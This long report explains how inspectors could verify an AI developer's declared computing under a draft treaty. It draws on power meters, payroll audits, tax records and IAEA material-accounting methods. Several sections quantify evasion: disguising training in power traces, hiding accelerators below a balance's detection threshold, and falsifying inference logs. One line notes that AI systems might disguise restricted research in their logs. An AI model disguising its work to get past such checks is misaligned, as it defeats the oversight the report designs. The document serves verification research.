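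Ordinary billing data are far too coarse to show individual training cycles. A 15-minute reading averages together about 900 cycles, and a monthly bill averages more than two million. Hourly patterns are not much help either. Training looks like a steady industrial load at that resolution, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), while demand from users rises and falls during the day. But a site that both trains models and serves users can look steady too. Li estimated that the power used by Alibaba's fleet, which did both, varied by only about 6% of the average within a day.

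A developer could try to hide the cycle in its power use, but of the eight methods Kimpson and colleagues simulated, only large random changes in the amount of work per cycle were effective. The best version hid 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the detection program still caught 87% of runs within a day, with about one false alarm per thousand site-days. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more computing to get the same result. A battery that smoothed the site's power might be a cheaper disguise, unless the inspector put the meter between the battery and the accelerators. Other machinery with a regular cycle could also cause false alarms. Nobody has yet tested the detection method on a real data centre.

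Sensors on individual accelerators have performed well in laboratory tests. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models it had not seen before. They then disguised training in four ways, which made it 28% to 69% slower. The hardest disguise to detect mixed small model updates with inference. The software detected it 48% to 88% of the time at first, and at least 98% of the time after the researchers added a check for the brief drop in power during each update.

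Inspectors might be able to detect hidden training without examples of it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200's supply current during its declared work and then looked for anything different. The method caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, it depends on the initial recordings containing only declared work. When Kimpson included 90 seconds of training in the roughly half hour of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the method completely missed one form of hidden training.

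Besides training, an inspector wants to find inference done for research, but none of these studies tried to distinguish it from inference for customers.

### What crypto-mining cases show

Governments have used electricity records to look for hidden computing. Cryptocurrency miners run computers day and night, so their electricity use is large and steady, like that of an AI data centre. Malaysia's energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had found 13,827 premises using stolen electricity for mining since 2020. The thefts cost the utility about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), or roughly $80,000 per site. At 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, $80,000 of electricity would run about 70 H100s for a year.

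Utilities can detect theft by comparing the energy that passes through a local transformer with the total billed to the customers it supplies, and investigating if too much is missing. But this finds only energy that isn't billed. A developer hiding accelerators would probably pay its bills in full, so the utility would have no reason to complain. An inspector would have to ask for a list of large, steady loads and find out what each one was. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would draw about 1.2 MW, as much as 1,000 American homes, and many ordinary factories use more. This may be why the draft treaty does not rate electricity monitoring for clusters below 10,000 H100-equivalents.

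China's experience was less encouraging. After the government ordered a crackdown on mining in May 2021, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that the country's share of global bitcoin mining fell from 34% in June to zero in July, then rose to 22% in September. The Centre concluded that many miners had gone underground, using off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. Its estimates relied on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so mining may never have stopped. Officials in Jiangsu province also used internet traffic to look for miners. They found 4,502 addresses linked to mining and estimated that the computers behind them used 260,000 kWh a day, or about 11 MW on average.

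### When the bill misses the computing

A developer that generates its own power may have a small electricity bill or none. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, published thermal images that showed at least 33 gas turbines giving off heat at Colossus 1. xAI, which owned the site at the time, had applied for permits for 15. An inspector could use thermal images, permit applications and the gas supplier's invoices. But gas adds another uncertainty to the conversion, because a simple turbine turns about 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity and the most efficient plants about 60%. A site running on solar panels and batteries would have no fuel bill.

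At a shared site, the landlord may get one bill for the whole building, so the inspector would need the landlord's own meter readings for each tenant. These readings are still a counterparty record, but the landlord may have less reason than a utility to keep them accurate.

Mixed generations of accelerators are harder to deal with, because newer ones do more computing with the same energy. Nvidia rates the eight-accelerator DGX H100 at 32 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOP is a million billion operations a second). It rates the successor, the DGX B200, at 72 petaFLOPS, with a maximum draw of about 14.3 kW. If the developer secretly replaced its H100s with B200s and kept the same load and overhead, 429 GWh would run only 28,500 B200s, but they would have the computing power of about 64,000 H100s. The bill would not change, and the developer could declare 40,000 H100s while having 60% more computing power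 than that. An inspector would need the serial numbers, or a look inside the racks, to detect the swap.

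## Hiring and payroll

The fictional developer's cash table includes $1,100 million for staff. An inspector can use payroll records to see who received that money, and auditors in other fields have methods for finding out which projects employees worked on. These records become less informative as AI systems take over research from people.

### Who else holds a record of pay

When a company buys equipment, the seller keeps its own record of the sale. PBMares, a US accounting firm, points out that labour is different, because no outside invoice or receipt supports it. That is a weakness if the inspector wants to know what someone worked on. But pay creates many records outside the company, because an employer divides it among several recipients. The figures in the table are invented, for a developer with 2,200 employees.

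| Part of the staff cost | $ million | Recipient | What the recipient can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay | 600 | Employees, through their banks | Names, dates and amounts |
| Income tax and employees' social insurance | 340 | Tax office | Each person's pay for the year |
| Employer's social insurance | 40 | Tax office | Total wages |
| Pension contributions | 50 | Pension provider | Who belongs to the plan and since when |
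| Health insurance and other benefits | 70 | Insurers | Who has cover |
| **Total** | **1,100** | | |

US employers report total wages to the tax office every quarter. Once a year they also report each person's pay on Form W-2, and the employee gets a copy. British employers report each person's pay on or before every payday. To hide 20 researchers completely, a developer would have to leave them out of all these reports, and the researchers would have to accept having no official record of their income.

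AI companies also pay staff in shares, which cost no cash and so do not appear in the table. The firm that administers the share plan has a list of who received shares and when. If someone on that list has no salary, the inspector should ask why. The US Department of Labor also publishes the job title, workplace and wage that an employer must submit before it can sponsor a foreign specialist for an H-1B visa.

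People who are not employees are harder to find. Freelancers and staffing agencies send invoices, which may not name the people who did the work. Some companies hire abroad through an "employer of record", a firm that formally employs the staff and sends one bill for all of them. The developer's unexplained $50 million payment to a consultancy for "technical services" would cover about 100 people at $500,000 each, the developer's average cost per employee.

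### Matching the payroll to declared teams

A payroll list shows who worked for the developer, but not what they did. Companies that bill customers by the hour track this with project codes that staff enter on timesheets. An AI developer may have no such codes, because nobody pays for its research by the hour. The inspector would then have to rely on the personnel system, which records each employee's team and manager, and on signs such as which source code each person can edit.

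Suppose the developer's declaration names the technical staff on each research project. The inspector compares these names with a list from the company that processes the payroll:

| Line | Technical staff |
|---|---|
| On the payroll | 1,560 |
| Named on a declared project | −1,500 |
| On long-term leave | −25 |
| Started after the developer drew up its project list | −15 |
| **Left to interview** | **20** |

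The 20 people cost about $10 million a year, less than 1% of the staff total and far below the $43 million threshold of the developer's financial auditor. An inspector would probably miss them by comparing totals but can identify each one by comparing names. Some may explain in an interview that they maintain tools for every project, which their managers and code changes should confirm. The inspector would look more closely at anyone who could not describe their work or had been told not to.

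The inspector should also look for people who are named on a project but missing from the payroll. They may be contractors or employees of an affiliate, or the developer may have invented them to make a harmless project look large enough to need the computing it claims.

### How defence auditors check who is working on what

The US government reimburses some defence contractors for their costs, so a contractor can profit by charging the government for hours that staff spent on other work. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) looks for such charges. An AI developer that recorded hours of forbidden work under a permitted project would be hiding the work rather than seeking reimbursement, but the false entry would look much the same.

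One of the agency's methods is the floor check, in which auditors go and see whether staff are at work. Under the DCAA's *Incurred Cost Audit Procedures* (2025), a floor check in person goes roughly like this:

1. The auditors get a list of everyone assigned to a department, with their job types, shifts and home-working days. They choose names from it at random or by judgement.
2. They look for each person at their place of work. A company representative may come along, but the person's manager should normally stay away.
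3. They ask each person what they are working on and how they record their time, and watch some of the work.
4. If the person's last timesheet names a different project, they ask why.
5. They find out why anyone on the list is absent, and why anyone at work is missing from the list.
6. They compare their notes with the payroll and the final record of hours for each project.

Auditors decide case by case whether to announce a visit. During a surprise visit, they have to be careful about asking the company to help find an employee, because that warns the company. They can download timesheets beforehand so that nobody can change an entry just before an interview. They can check home workers by telephone or video. If someone works in a secure area, the agency tells auditors to have a colleague with the right clearance do the check rather than skip that person.

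The DCAA also advises auditors to check a whole department when government and commercial work share the same space. An AI inspector should do the same, since staff doing restricted research would be unlikely to sit in the team declared as doing it.

Cherry Bekaert's *Guidance on DCAA Labor Interviews and Floor Checks* lists employee interviews among the Defense Contract Audit Agency's mandatory annual requirements. When there are strong signs of false charges, auditors hold longer interviews, asking employees what percentage of their time they spent on each project and requesting evidence such as reports or drawings. If the auditors did no floor checks during the year, they can use bank statements, payroll-processor records or travel claims to confirm that someone worked there, but these records reveal much less about the work.

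In the Defense Department Inspector General's training scenario *Employee Existence and Verification of Labor Charging Practices Audit*, an auditor samples 24 of a contractor's 73 employees and can't find two of them, although the timekeeping system shows them at work. The manager goes to his office to contact them, then returns and says he has remembered that they are on a training course all week. The auditor should not simply accept this. The recommended steps include interviewing the two employees later, looking at their desks, and reviewing their personnel files and earlier timesheets.

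A sample of 24 would be much too small for the fictional developer. Suppose it had falsely listed the 20 unexplained people under a declared project, so that comparing names found nothing. The chance that a random sample of 24 would miss all of them is roughly:

*(1 − 24 ÷ 1,560)²⁰ ≈ 73%*

The inspector would have to interview about 216 people for a 95% chance of meeting at least one of the 20. That person might have a prepared answer, and an inspector who did not understand AI research might believe it. The DCAA lets auditors bring a technical specialist, and an AI inspector would almost always need one.

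### Research tax credits

US companies can claim a tax credit for increasing their research spending, including wages. The government therefore already asks many of them to divide their research payroll by project. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025), this breakdown becomes compulsory for most claimants for tax years beginning after 2025, so companies will generally file the first compulsory ones in 2027.

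The form asks for spending on each "business component", which is a product, process, piece of software or similar thing that the company is trying to create or improve. For each one, the company enters:

- wages of the people who did the research
- wages of their direct supervisors
- wages of direct support staff
- the cost of supplies
- the rent of computers on other companies' premises
- payments to research contractors.

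A company lists its components from most to least expensive until they cover at least 80% of its total claim or it has listed 50, and reports the rest as one total. Certain start-ups are exempt, as are companies with at most $1.5 million in research expenses and at most $50 million in average annual receipts that claim the credit on an original return.

The form would show an AI inspector a project's wages next to its rented computing. Each component's name or code should also match the company's books, so the inspector could trace it in the ledger. But a small project could appear only as part of the final total, and the form has no column for accelerators that the developer owns. Most payments to contractors count at only 65% of their value, so the $50 million consultancy bill would appear as $32.5 million if the developer claimed it. The credit also excludes research outside the United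 States.

Companies gain by overstating their research to claim the tax credit, while a developer under an AI agreement might gain by declaring too little. The developer could leave a secret project out of its tax claim and lose only the credit. The tax form is therefore a poor test of whether a declaration is complete. However, a project that appears on the form but not in the declaration would need a very good explanation.

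Court cases show how hard it is to connect wages to projects afterwards. In *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2023), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a shipbuilder's claim for work on 11 vessels. The claim included $609,276 in wages for managers, engineers and other staff outside production. The company had estimated the share of each person's time spent on research, but had not divided the total by vessel. One witness thought 60% was reasonable for the lead engineer, although the evidence showed that he also managed payrolls, dealt with customers and put together bids. The court rejected the estimates as arbitrary, and the company lost the whole claim.

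The same court reached a similar result a year later in *Moore v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*. A scoreboard manufacturer's owner and her husband had claimed the credit for the pay of the company's president. The company's payroll records showed employees' hours but not their tasks, and the president could not estimate how much of his time he had spent on qualifying research.

Courts do not always demand timesheets. In February 2026 the US Tax Court decided *George v. Commissioner*, a case about a poultry producer's research. According to Tax Controversy 360's *Pilot models at scale*, the company had no detailed time logs but showed that it had experimented through credible testimony and other records. However, Weaver's *Don’t Let Your Research Tax Credits Fly the Coop* notes that the company claimed only for supplies, because dividing wages among so many employees was too difficult.

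In all these cases the taxpayer had to prove its claim, so missing records counted against it. An AI agreement could copy this rule by treating staff time as unexplained until the developer connects it to a declared project. This would give developers a reason to keep good records from the start.

### What hiring shows from outside

An inspector can learn something about a developer's staff without the developer's cooperation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that headcount and hiring trends are partly visible on public sites such as LinkedIn. Economists already use job advertisements and online CVs to estimate how much companies invest in AI.

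Staff moves may be more revealing than advertisements because so few people can do this research. Scher puts the number of people relevant to the most advanced AI at thousands or tens of thousands. If 30 researchers left a declared developer within a few months and joined a company with no products and no declaration, their online profiles might show the move, and the tax office would know their new employer from its payroll reports.

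Researchers' silence can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on it in secret.

Signs in hiring data are good reasons to ask questions, but weak evidence on their own. Companies advertise jobs they never fill, describe them vaguely, and often approach well-known researchers privately. Staff on a secret project can leave their online profiles unchanged. There seems to be no published test of whether hiring data could reveal a hidden AI project, or how many false alarms it would cause.

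### Signs that AI is replacing staff

All of these methods assume that people do the research. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI systems have taken over AI research and what follows from it. Three of them overlap with the records that a financial inspector would collect:

| Metric | What it measures | Possible sign of automation | Feasibility, according to Chan and colleagues |
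|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of AI researchers | Fewer researchers, or a wider gap between the best and the rest | Moderate to high |
| Distribution of computing | Computing used for training, experiments, internal inference, customers and other purposes | More internal inference, especially relative to customer use | Moderate to high |
| Capital share | Computing as a percentage of research spending | A rising percentage | High |

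The headcount would leave out business staff and people who build products on existing models. Personnel departments already have these numbers, but they are hard to interpret because hiring also depends on funding and the labour market. AI tools can also make each researcher more valuable until no tasks are left for humans. A developer could therefore automate most of its research while employing more people. An inspector who took a growing payroll as proof that automation was limited might be badly wrong.

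The distribution of computing is closer to what an inspector wants to know. Developers probably track it carefully to control costs, though they may classify the same work differently. This information is also highly sensitive, because it would show competitors how much computing a company has and how productively the company uses it.

The third metric has an exact formula:

*Capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100*

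Total research spending includes staff, computing and other costs, most of which companies already calculate for budgets and taxes. Computing's share of the total can rise because a developer started a large training run, paid higher prices or wasted computing. The share also depends on the accounting method. If the developer bought an accelerator for $31,250, its cash spending would include the full price at once, while its accounts might spread the cost over five years. An inspector would therefore have to use the same method every year.

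Chan and colleagues designed the metrics to inform companies and governments, and they acknowledge that outsiders would have difficulty verifying figures that companies collect about themselves. A company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Many of the metrics also detect automation only after it has happened.

### How AI companies divide their spending

Epoch AI has estimated the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, including pay in shares. The last row is a calculation from Epoch AI's figures that counts all staff and other costs as research, which gives the lowest possible capital share.

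| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| **Total** | **9,700** | **314** | **312** |
| **Lowest possible capital share** | **59%** | **51%** | **60%** |

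The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026. Anthropic's come from press reports of its projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. All three companies spent more on research computing than on staff, so payroll was already the smaller part of the evidence in 2025. A high share of spending on computing does not show that AI systems were doing the research, because training large models is expensive even when people make all the decisions.

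The fictional developer's capital share depends on how it labels its computing. Suppose half of its $2,600 million of computing and all of its $1,500 million of staff and other costs were for research. That share would be 46%. If it had labelled another $260 million of computing as customer service but used it for internal inference for research, the true share would be 51%. Its payroll and total computing bill would be the same in both cases, so an inspector could not tell which share was right without knowing who had used the computing.

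### Counting internal inference instead of salaries

Scher argues that most AI research needs both people and computing until AI systems become good enough at it, after which "only compute is needed". Hiring would then reveal little about a hidden project, and an inspector would have to measure the work of AI systems instead.

The simplest measure is the number of accelerator-hours a developer spends on internal inference. The 20 unexplained employees cost $10 million, which would rent 3.65 million accelerator-hours at $2.74 each, or 417 accelerators for a year. If each accelerator could run four AI agents at once, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same money would buy 14.6 million agent-hours, compared with about 40,000 hours of work from the 20 people. An agent-hour may be worth much more or less than an hour of a researcher's time, so the comparison shows only how much work could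 move off the payroll for the same money.

Several records could show what the agents did:

- The software that passes requests to a model can log which account made each request and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processed.
- The system that assigns jobs to accelerators can record which team's models ran on them, and for how long.
- The finance department may charge each team's budget for the inference it uses.
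- If staff use another company's model, that company sends a bill, usually based on tokens.

The developer writes the first three of these records itself, so only the last gives the inspector a copy held outside the company. Paying an employee leaves records with a bank, a tax office and probably a pension provider. An AI agent running on the developer's own accelerators isn't paid, so it leaves no such records. If the accelerators are rented, their hours appear on a cloud bill, but the bill doesn't distinguish an agent's work from any other use.

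In other ways, AI systems are easier to check than people. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, often including intermediate reasoning, and Scher notes that monitoring them intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring employees. Inspectors could use software to search these logs for restricted research. But AI systems or their users might disguise the work, and the search would cover only logs from accelerators inspectors already knew about.

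An inspector could also use the tax examiners' unit-and-volume method to test whether the logs are complete:

*Expected accelerator-hours = tokens in the request log ÷ tokens per accelerator-hour*

Suppose an internal model's log shows 18 trillion tokens, and a test on the same type of accelerator produces 1.8 million tokens an hour. The model should have needed 10 million accelerator-hours. If the job records show 12 million, the developer has to explain the other 2 million. The accelerators may have been waiting for requests, or the requests may have been longer or less efficient to process than those in the test. Otherwise, some requests are missing from the log. The inspector would have to run the test with a realistic mix of requests, because throughput can vary several-fold with the mix.

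As long as people direct the agents, they could still help explain these records. Chan and colleagues suggest software that tracks how researchers divide their time between doing research and supervising AI, though they recognise that employees may object on privacy grounds. An inspector doing a floor check could get similar information by asking each researcher which agents they ran the previous week, for which project and under which account. The inspector could then look up those accounts in the request log and ask who was responsible for the others.

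## Combining the records into one balance of computing time

Vendor records, cloud bills, meters and payrolls each cover part of a developer's work. An inspector can combine them by treating accelerator-hours as goods that a company received and used up. The residual is the time left after subtracting every known use:

*Residual = accelerators × hours − customer inference − declared research − idle and maintenance time*

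The fictional developer's 100,000 accelerators supply 876 million accelerator-hours a year. Suppose it declares 480 million for serving customers, 260 million for research (training, experiments and internal inference) and 136 million for idle time and repairs. These add up to 876 million, so the residual is zero.

The inspector and the developer first have to agree on a counting rule. In this example, an accelerator's time counts towards whichever job has reserved it, even while it waits for data, and counts as idle only when no job has reserved it. Without such a rule, they could count the 149.8 million hours in which the rented machines were running but not busy as either job time or idle time.

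Every line is an estimate, so a real balance would almost never come to zero. The inspector needs to know how large a residual must be to be significant, and nuclear inspectors have a standard method for calculating this.

### Material unaccounted for

Plants that process uranium or plutonium often handle it as powder, liquid or gas. Staff can't count it, so they weigh it, sample it and accept some error. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, defines the resulting gap in the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary:

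*Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock*

Receipts here include anything else that adds to the stock, such as production, and shipments include anything that reduces it, such as waste. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. According to its books, 600 kg should be left. If staff measure 597 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. If the measurement error is about 6 kg, the inspector would have no reason to suspect theft.

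Under IAEA safeguards, material unaccounted for should be zero at a site that handles only whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and any other result needs investigating. Accelerators are like the fuel assemblies because an inspector can match each one by serial number, but accelerator-hours are more like the powder.

The IAEA also publishes the error it expects when a plant closes its balance. The figures date from the 1970s and are based on operating experience. They are 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for making uranium fuel, 1% for separating plutonium from spent fuel, 4% for scrap stores and 25% for waste stores.

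At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA assumes could be enough for a bomb. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. AI inspectors would have the same difficulty, because the amount of computing that breaks a rule stays fixed while developers' fleets grow.

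*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) matches 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions. The AI version of the itemised stock list that a nuclear plant submits would be a report of all the hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve for now, because no international body has the power to demand such reports.

Computing time also differs from uranium in that unused hours can't be stored, so there is no opening or closing stock to measure. A nuclear inspector who doubts a figure can often weigh the drum again, but an AI inspector can only recheck the records.

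### How much the developer could hide

The example assumes that an inspector can measure each line independently, with the invented percentage errors in the table. Each error is a standard deviation, so the true value lies within one error of the estimate about two-thirds of the time and within two errors about 95%.

| Line | Million accelerator-hours | Error | Error in million hours | Error squared |
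|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 876 | 1% | 8.76 | 76.7 |
| Customer inference | 480 | 4% | 19.2 | 368.6 |
| Declared research | 260 | 2% | 5.2 | 27.0 |
| Idle and maintenance | 136 | 5% | 6.8 | 46.2 |
| **Total of squares** | | | | **518.7** |

Adding the four errors would give 40 million hours, which is too pessimistic if they are independent, because an overestimate on one line will often offset an error on another. For independent errors, statisticians add the squares and take the square root:

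*Combined error = √518.7 ≈ 22.8 million accelerator-hours*

That is 2.6% of supply, more than twice the error the IAEA expects at a plutonium separation plant.

The inspector now has to choose an alarm level, the residual above which to investigate. If the developer is hiding nothing, the residual will usually fall within a few tens of millions of hours of zero. Under the normal distribution, it will exceed 1.645 times the combined error only 5% of the time, so an inspector willing to accept a false alarm in one out of 20 such cases would set the alarm level at 37.5 million hours.

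If the developer hides exactly 37.5 million hours, the measured residual is as likely to land below the alarm level as above it, and the inspector has only a 50% chance of noticing. To raise that chance to 95%, the hidden amount must exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 errors:

*Detectable amount = (1.645 + 1.645) × 22.8 million ≈ 75 million accelerator-hours*

Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, this comes to about 8,600 accelerators running all year. Smaller amounts would usually escape:

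| Hidden accelerators, running all year | Million hours | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 500 | 4.4 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 17.5 | 19% |
| 4,300 | 37.5 | 50% |
| 8,600 | 75 | 95% |

The 500 accelerators found in the vendors' sales records would therefore barely show in the balance, even if the inspector had included them in the supply. If the inspector did not know about them, the balance would miss them completely, because it would include neither their hours nor their work. The balance is for finding undeclared work on machines that the inspector already knows about.

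A lower false-alarm rate makes the test less likely to detect hidden accelerators. In 2001 the IAEA wrote that it usually set the rate at 5% or less, and its 2022 glossary gives 1% as a sample value. At 1%, the developer in the example could hide 10,300 accelerators before the inspector had a 95% chance of noticing. An agreement covering 20 honest developers would produce about one false alarm a year at 5% and one every five years at 1%.

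### What better measurement would gain

Customer inference accounts for 71% of the squared error, so the inspector should improve that line first. The table shows the effect if the other three errors stay the same.

| Error on customer inference | Combined error (million hours) | Detectable amount (million hours) | Accelerators running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 22.8 | 74.9 | 8,600 |
| 2% | 15.6 | 51.2 | 5,800 |
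| 1% | 13.2 | 43.3 | 4,900 |
| 0% | 12.2 | 40.3 | 4,600 |

Halving the error from 4% to 2% would let the inspector detect about 2,700 more accelerators. Removing the remaining 2% would add only about 1,200, because the error in the supply would then matter more. To detect about 1,100 hidden accelerators, the inspector would need to know the supply to within 0.1%, which serial numbers and itemised cloud bills might make possible, and every other line to within 0.5%.

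Estimating customer inference to within even 4% may be difficult. An inspector could get close with logs that show which machines served customers and when. Estimates based on customer payments would be much less accurate. If their error were 20%, the combined error would be about 97 million hours, enough for the developer to hide the equivalent of 36,000 accelerators.

The errors may not be independent either. If the inspector uses one estimate of tokens per accelerator-hour to check both customer inference and the internal inference in the research line, an error in that estimate will make both lines wrong in the same direction. In the worst case, where the two errors are perfectly correlated, the detectable amount would rise from 75 million to 88 million hours.

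The IAEA calls a mistake of this kind a systematic error. It stays the same over a series of measurements, so the inspector can't reduce it by repeating them. If the inspector measured customer inference separately each month with a 4% random error, the error for the whole year would fall to about 1.2%, whereas a 4% systematic error would still be 4%.

### Short bursts and slow leaks

Closing the balance every month would help the inspector detect a short burst of hidden work. If the percentage errors stayed the same, each monthly balance would have an error of about 1.9 million hours, and the inspector would have a 95% chance of noticing 6.2 million hidden hours in a single month. The annual balance would probably miss a burst of that size. Monthly balances would also produce more false alarms. With 12 separate tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest developer would have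 a 46% chance of triggering at least one.

A developer might instead divert a little computing time every month. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion, as opposed to abrupt diversion, and looks for it partly by adding up material unaccounted for over several years. Random errors partly cancel in the running total, while a steady loss keeps growing. Over four years, the developer's combined error would double to 45.5 million hours if the errors were random. The detectable amount would then be 150 million hours, or about 4,300 accelerators running throughout, half the number detectable over a single year. This gain would disappear if the errors were systematic, and four years is a long time to wait for an alarm about AI research.

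### When the developer adjusts the figures

So far the inspector has measured every line of the balance. The test loses most of its value if the developer supplies some of the figures, and the IAEA has named the ways a plant operator might exploit this.

In **diversion into MUF** (material unaccounted for), the operator removes material, leaves the loss in the accounts and relies on measurement error to explain it. The fictional developer could do this by hiding 20 million hours, which is less than one combined error.

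In **diversion into D**, the operator falsifies the accounts so that they balance. D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspector's own measurements. If the developer used 75 million hours for undeclared work and added them to customer inference, it would declare 480 million hours of inference instead of the true 405 million. An inspector who accepted the 480 million would find a residual of zero.

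The remedy is to check individual entries. The IAEA uses a simple formula to choose how many:

*Sample = N × (1 − β^(1/D))*

Here *N* is the number of entries, *D* (different from the *D* above) is the number of false entries the inspector wants to be able to find, and *β* is the acceptable chance of missing them all. If the developer's log divides the 480 million hours into 480,000 entries of 1,000 hours each, the inspector would need to check only 20 to have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of the 75,000 false entries. If only 1% of the entries were false, the inspector would need to check 300, as in the auditor's test of a ledger.

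Checking entries can therefore reveal much smaller amounts of misreported computing time than the balance can, as long as the inspector can tell when a selected entry is false. For customer inference, the inspector might match the entry to customers' requests or measure how much computing those requests need.

**MUF tuners** are entries, such as unverified waste or process losses, that an operator can adjust to get whatever result is convenient. An AI developer could use idle and maintenance time the same way unless the inspector checked it against cloud bills and power meters.

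A developer might calculate its idle time by subtracting its other uses from its supply, which would make the residual zero every year, whatever the machines had done. An inspector should therefore be wary of the exact zero in the fictional developer's declaration and ask how the company arrived at the 136 million.

### Rebuilding 15 years of production in South Africa

An inspector who arrives late may have to reconstruct the balance from old records. IAEA inspectors did this after South Africa agreed in September 1991 to put all its nuclear material under inspection. Its Pilot Enrichment Plant had produced high-enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, from 1978 to 1989 and had since closed. The inspectors could measure the uranium South Africa showed them, but they also had to establish that the plant had not made more.

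The inspectors started with a balance for uranium-235, the isotope that an enrichment plant concentrates. *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992) reports that their calculation showed an apparent discrepancy. The plant had measured its enriched uranium by the standards of the time, but had no formal programme for checking its measurements of depleted uranium, the leftover material, because managers thought it had little financial value. The state nuclear corporation had calculated its material unaccounted for each year, alongside its financial audits, but the inspectors considered those figures too uncertain to use.

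An AI developer's records might have a similar weakness, because a company has more commercial reason to measure the computing it sells than the computing it wastes.

The inspectors then turned to the plant's operating records. They compared:

- electricity use, which was available from 1980 onwards
- which parts of the plant had been working, and when
- registers of the uranium fed in and the products taken out
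- transfers of uranium to other facilities.

These records agreed with one another and with the declared production. The inspectors also analysed many samples of the uranium itself.

Two of the people involved later described the work in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States. One had used hand calculators to recreate 15 years of the plant's operation. Before he knew how much high-enriched uranium South Africa had declared, he estimated how much the plant could reasonably have made, so the declaration could not influence his answer. To check whether the records were genuine, the inspectors also took samples to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated the ink and paper. According to PNNL, all the results agreed.

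The inspectors substantially reduced the discrepancy after four more visits and a closer look at the records. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the balance was consistent with the uranium fed into the plant, and that the amount of high-enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with the amount declared. The inspectors had not yet resolved a discrepancy at a second plant, which made low-enriched uranium, and gave it a lower priority.

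These conclusions were cautious. The IAEA's head said in the *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation by the Minister* that the wording reflected the "difficulty, indeed impossibility" of categorical statements in this kind of work. An independent estimate shows how much uncertainty could remain. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, put the country's output at the equivalent of 735 kg of 90%-enriched uranium, give or take 53 kg. That margin contains about 48 kg of uranium-235, almost twice the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb.

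The inspectors were also lucky that South Africa had kept many of its records since the mid-1970s, although the rules required it to keep them for only five years. An AI agreement would have to say how long developers must keep logs of the jobs their accelerators ran, because computing leaves behind no physical by-product like depleted uranium. The inspectors in South Africa had less access to counterparty records. The country withheld the shipping documents for some of its imported uranium to protect the identity of foreign suppliers.

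The balance also did not show what the uranium had been for. The 1992 report did not mention a weapons programme. In March 1993 South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the inspection system. One of the inspectors recalls in the PNNL conversations that the country had far too much high-enriched uranium for its research reactor, so the agency would have had to raise the question anyway. This is a recollection from years later, but the reasoning is sound, because a quantity much too large for its declared purpose gives an inspector grounds to ask about other purposes.

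### How much research a published model explains

An AI inspector would want to apply the same reasoning to the 260 million hours that the developer declares as research. One way is to look at what the research produced. Outsiders can often estimate how many arithmetic operations a developer used to train a released model, and convert them into accelerator-hours and money. Researchers at Epoch AI have done this for three companies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used this formula:

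*Cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per accelerator-hour*

The peak speed is in operations per second, and utilisation is the share of it that the accelerator achieves in practice. The division gives the number of accelerator-hours. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main stage of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For the later reinforcement learning stage, in which a model learns from feedback on its own answers, they give a utilisation of 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix.

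An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations on accelerators of that speed would take about 11 million accelerator-hours at 25% utilisation, which would cost $25 million at $2.25 an hour. The cost would be $12 million with the most favourable utilisation and price in Denain and Wu's ranges, and $56 million with the least favourable.

The same formula shows roughly how many training runs the developer could do with 75 million hidden hours. The draft treaty's estimate that 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days assumes that the chips run at almost full speed. At that speed, 75 million hours would be enough for about 270 training runs at the treaty's limit, compared with about 67 at 25% utilisation.

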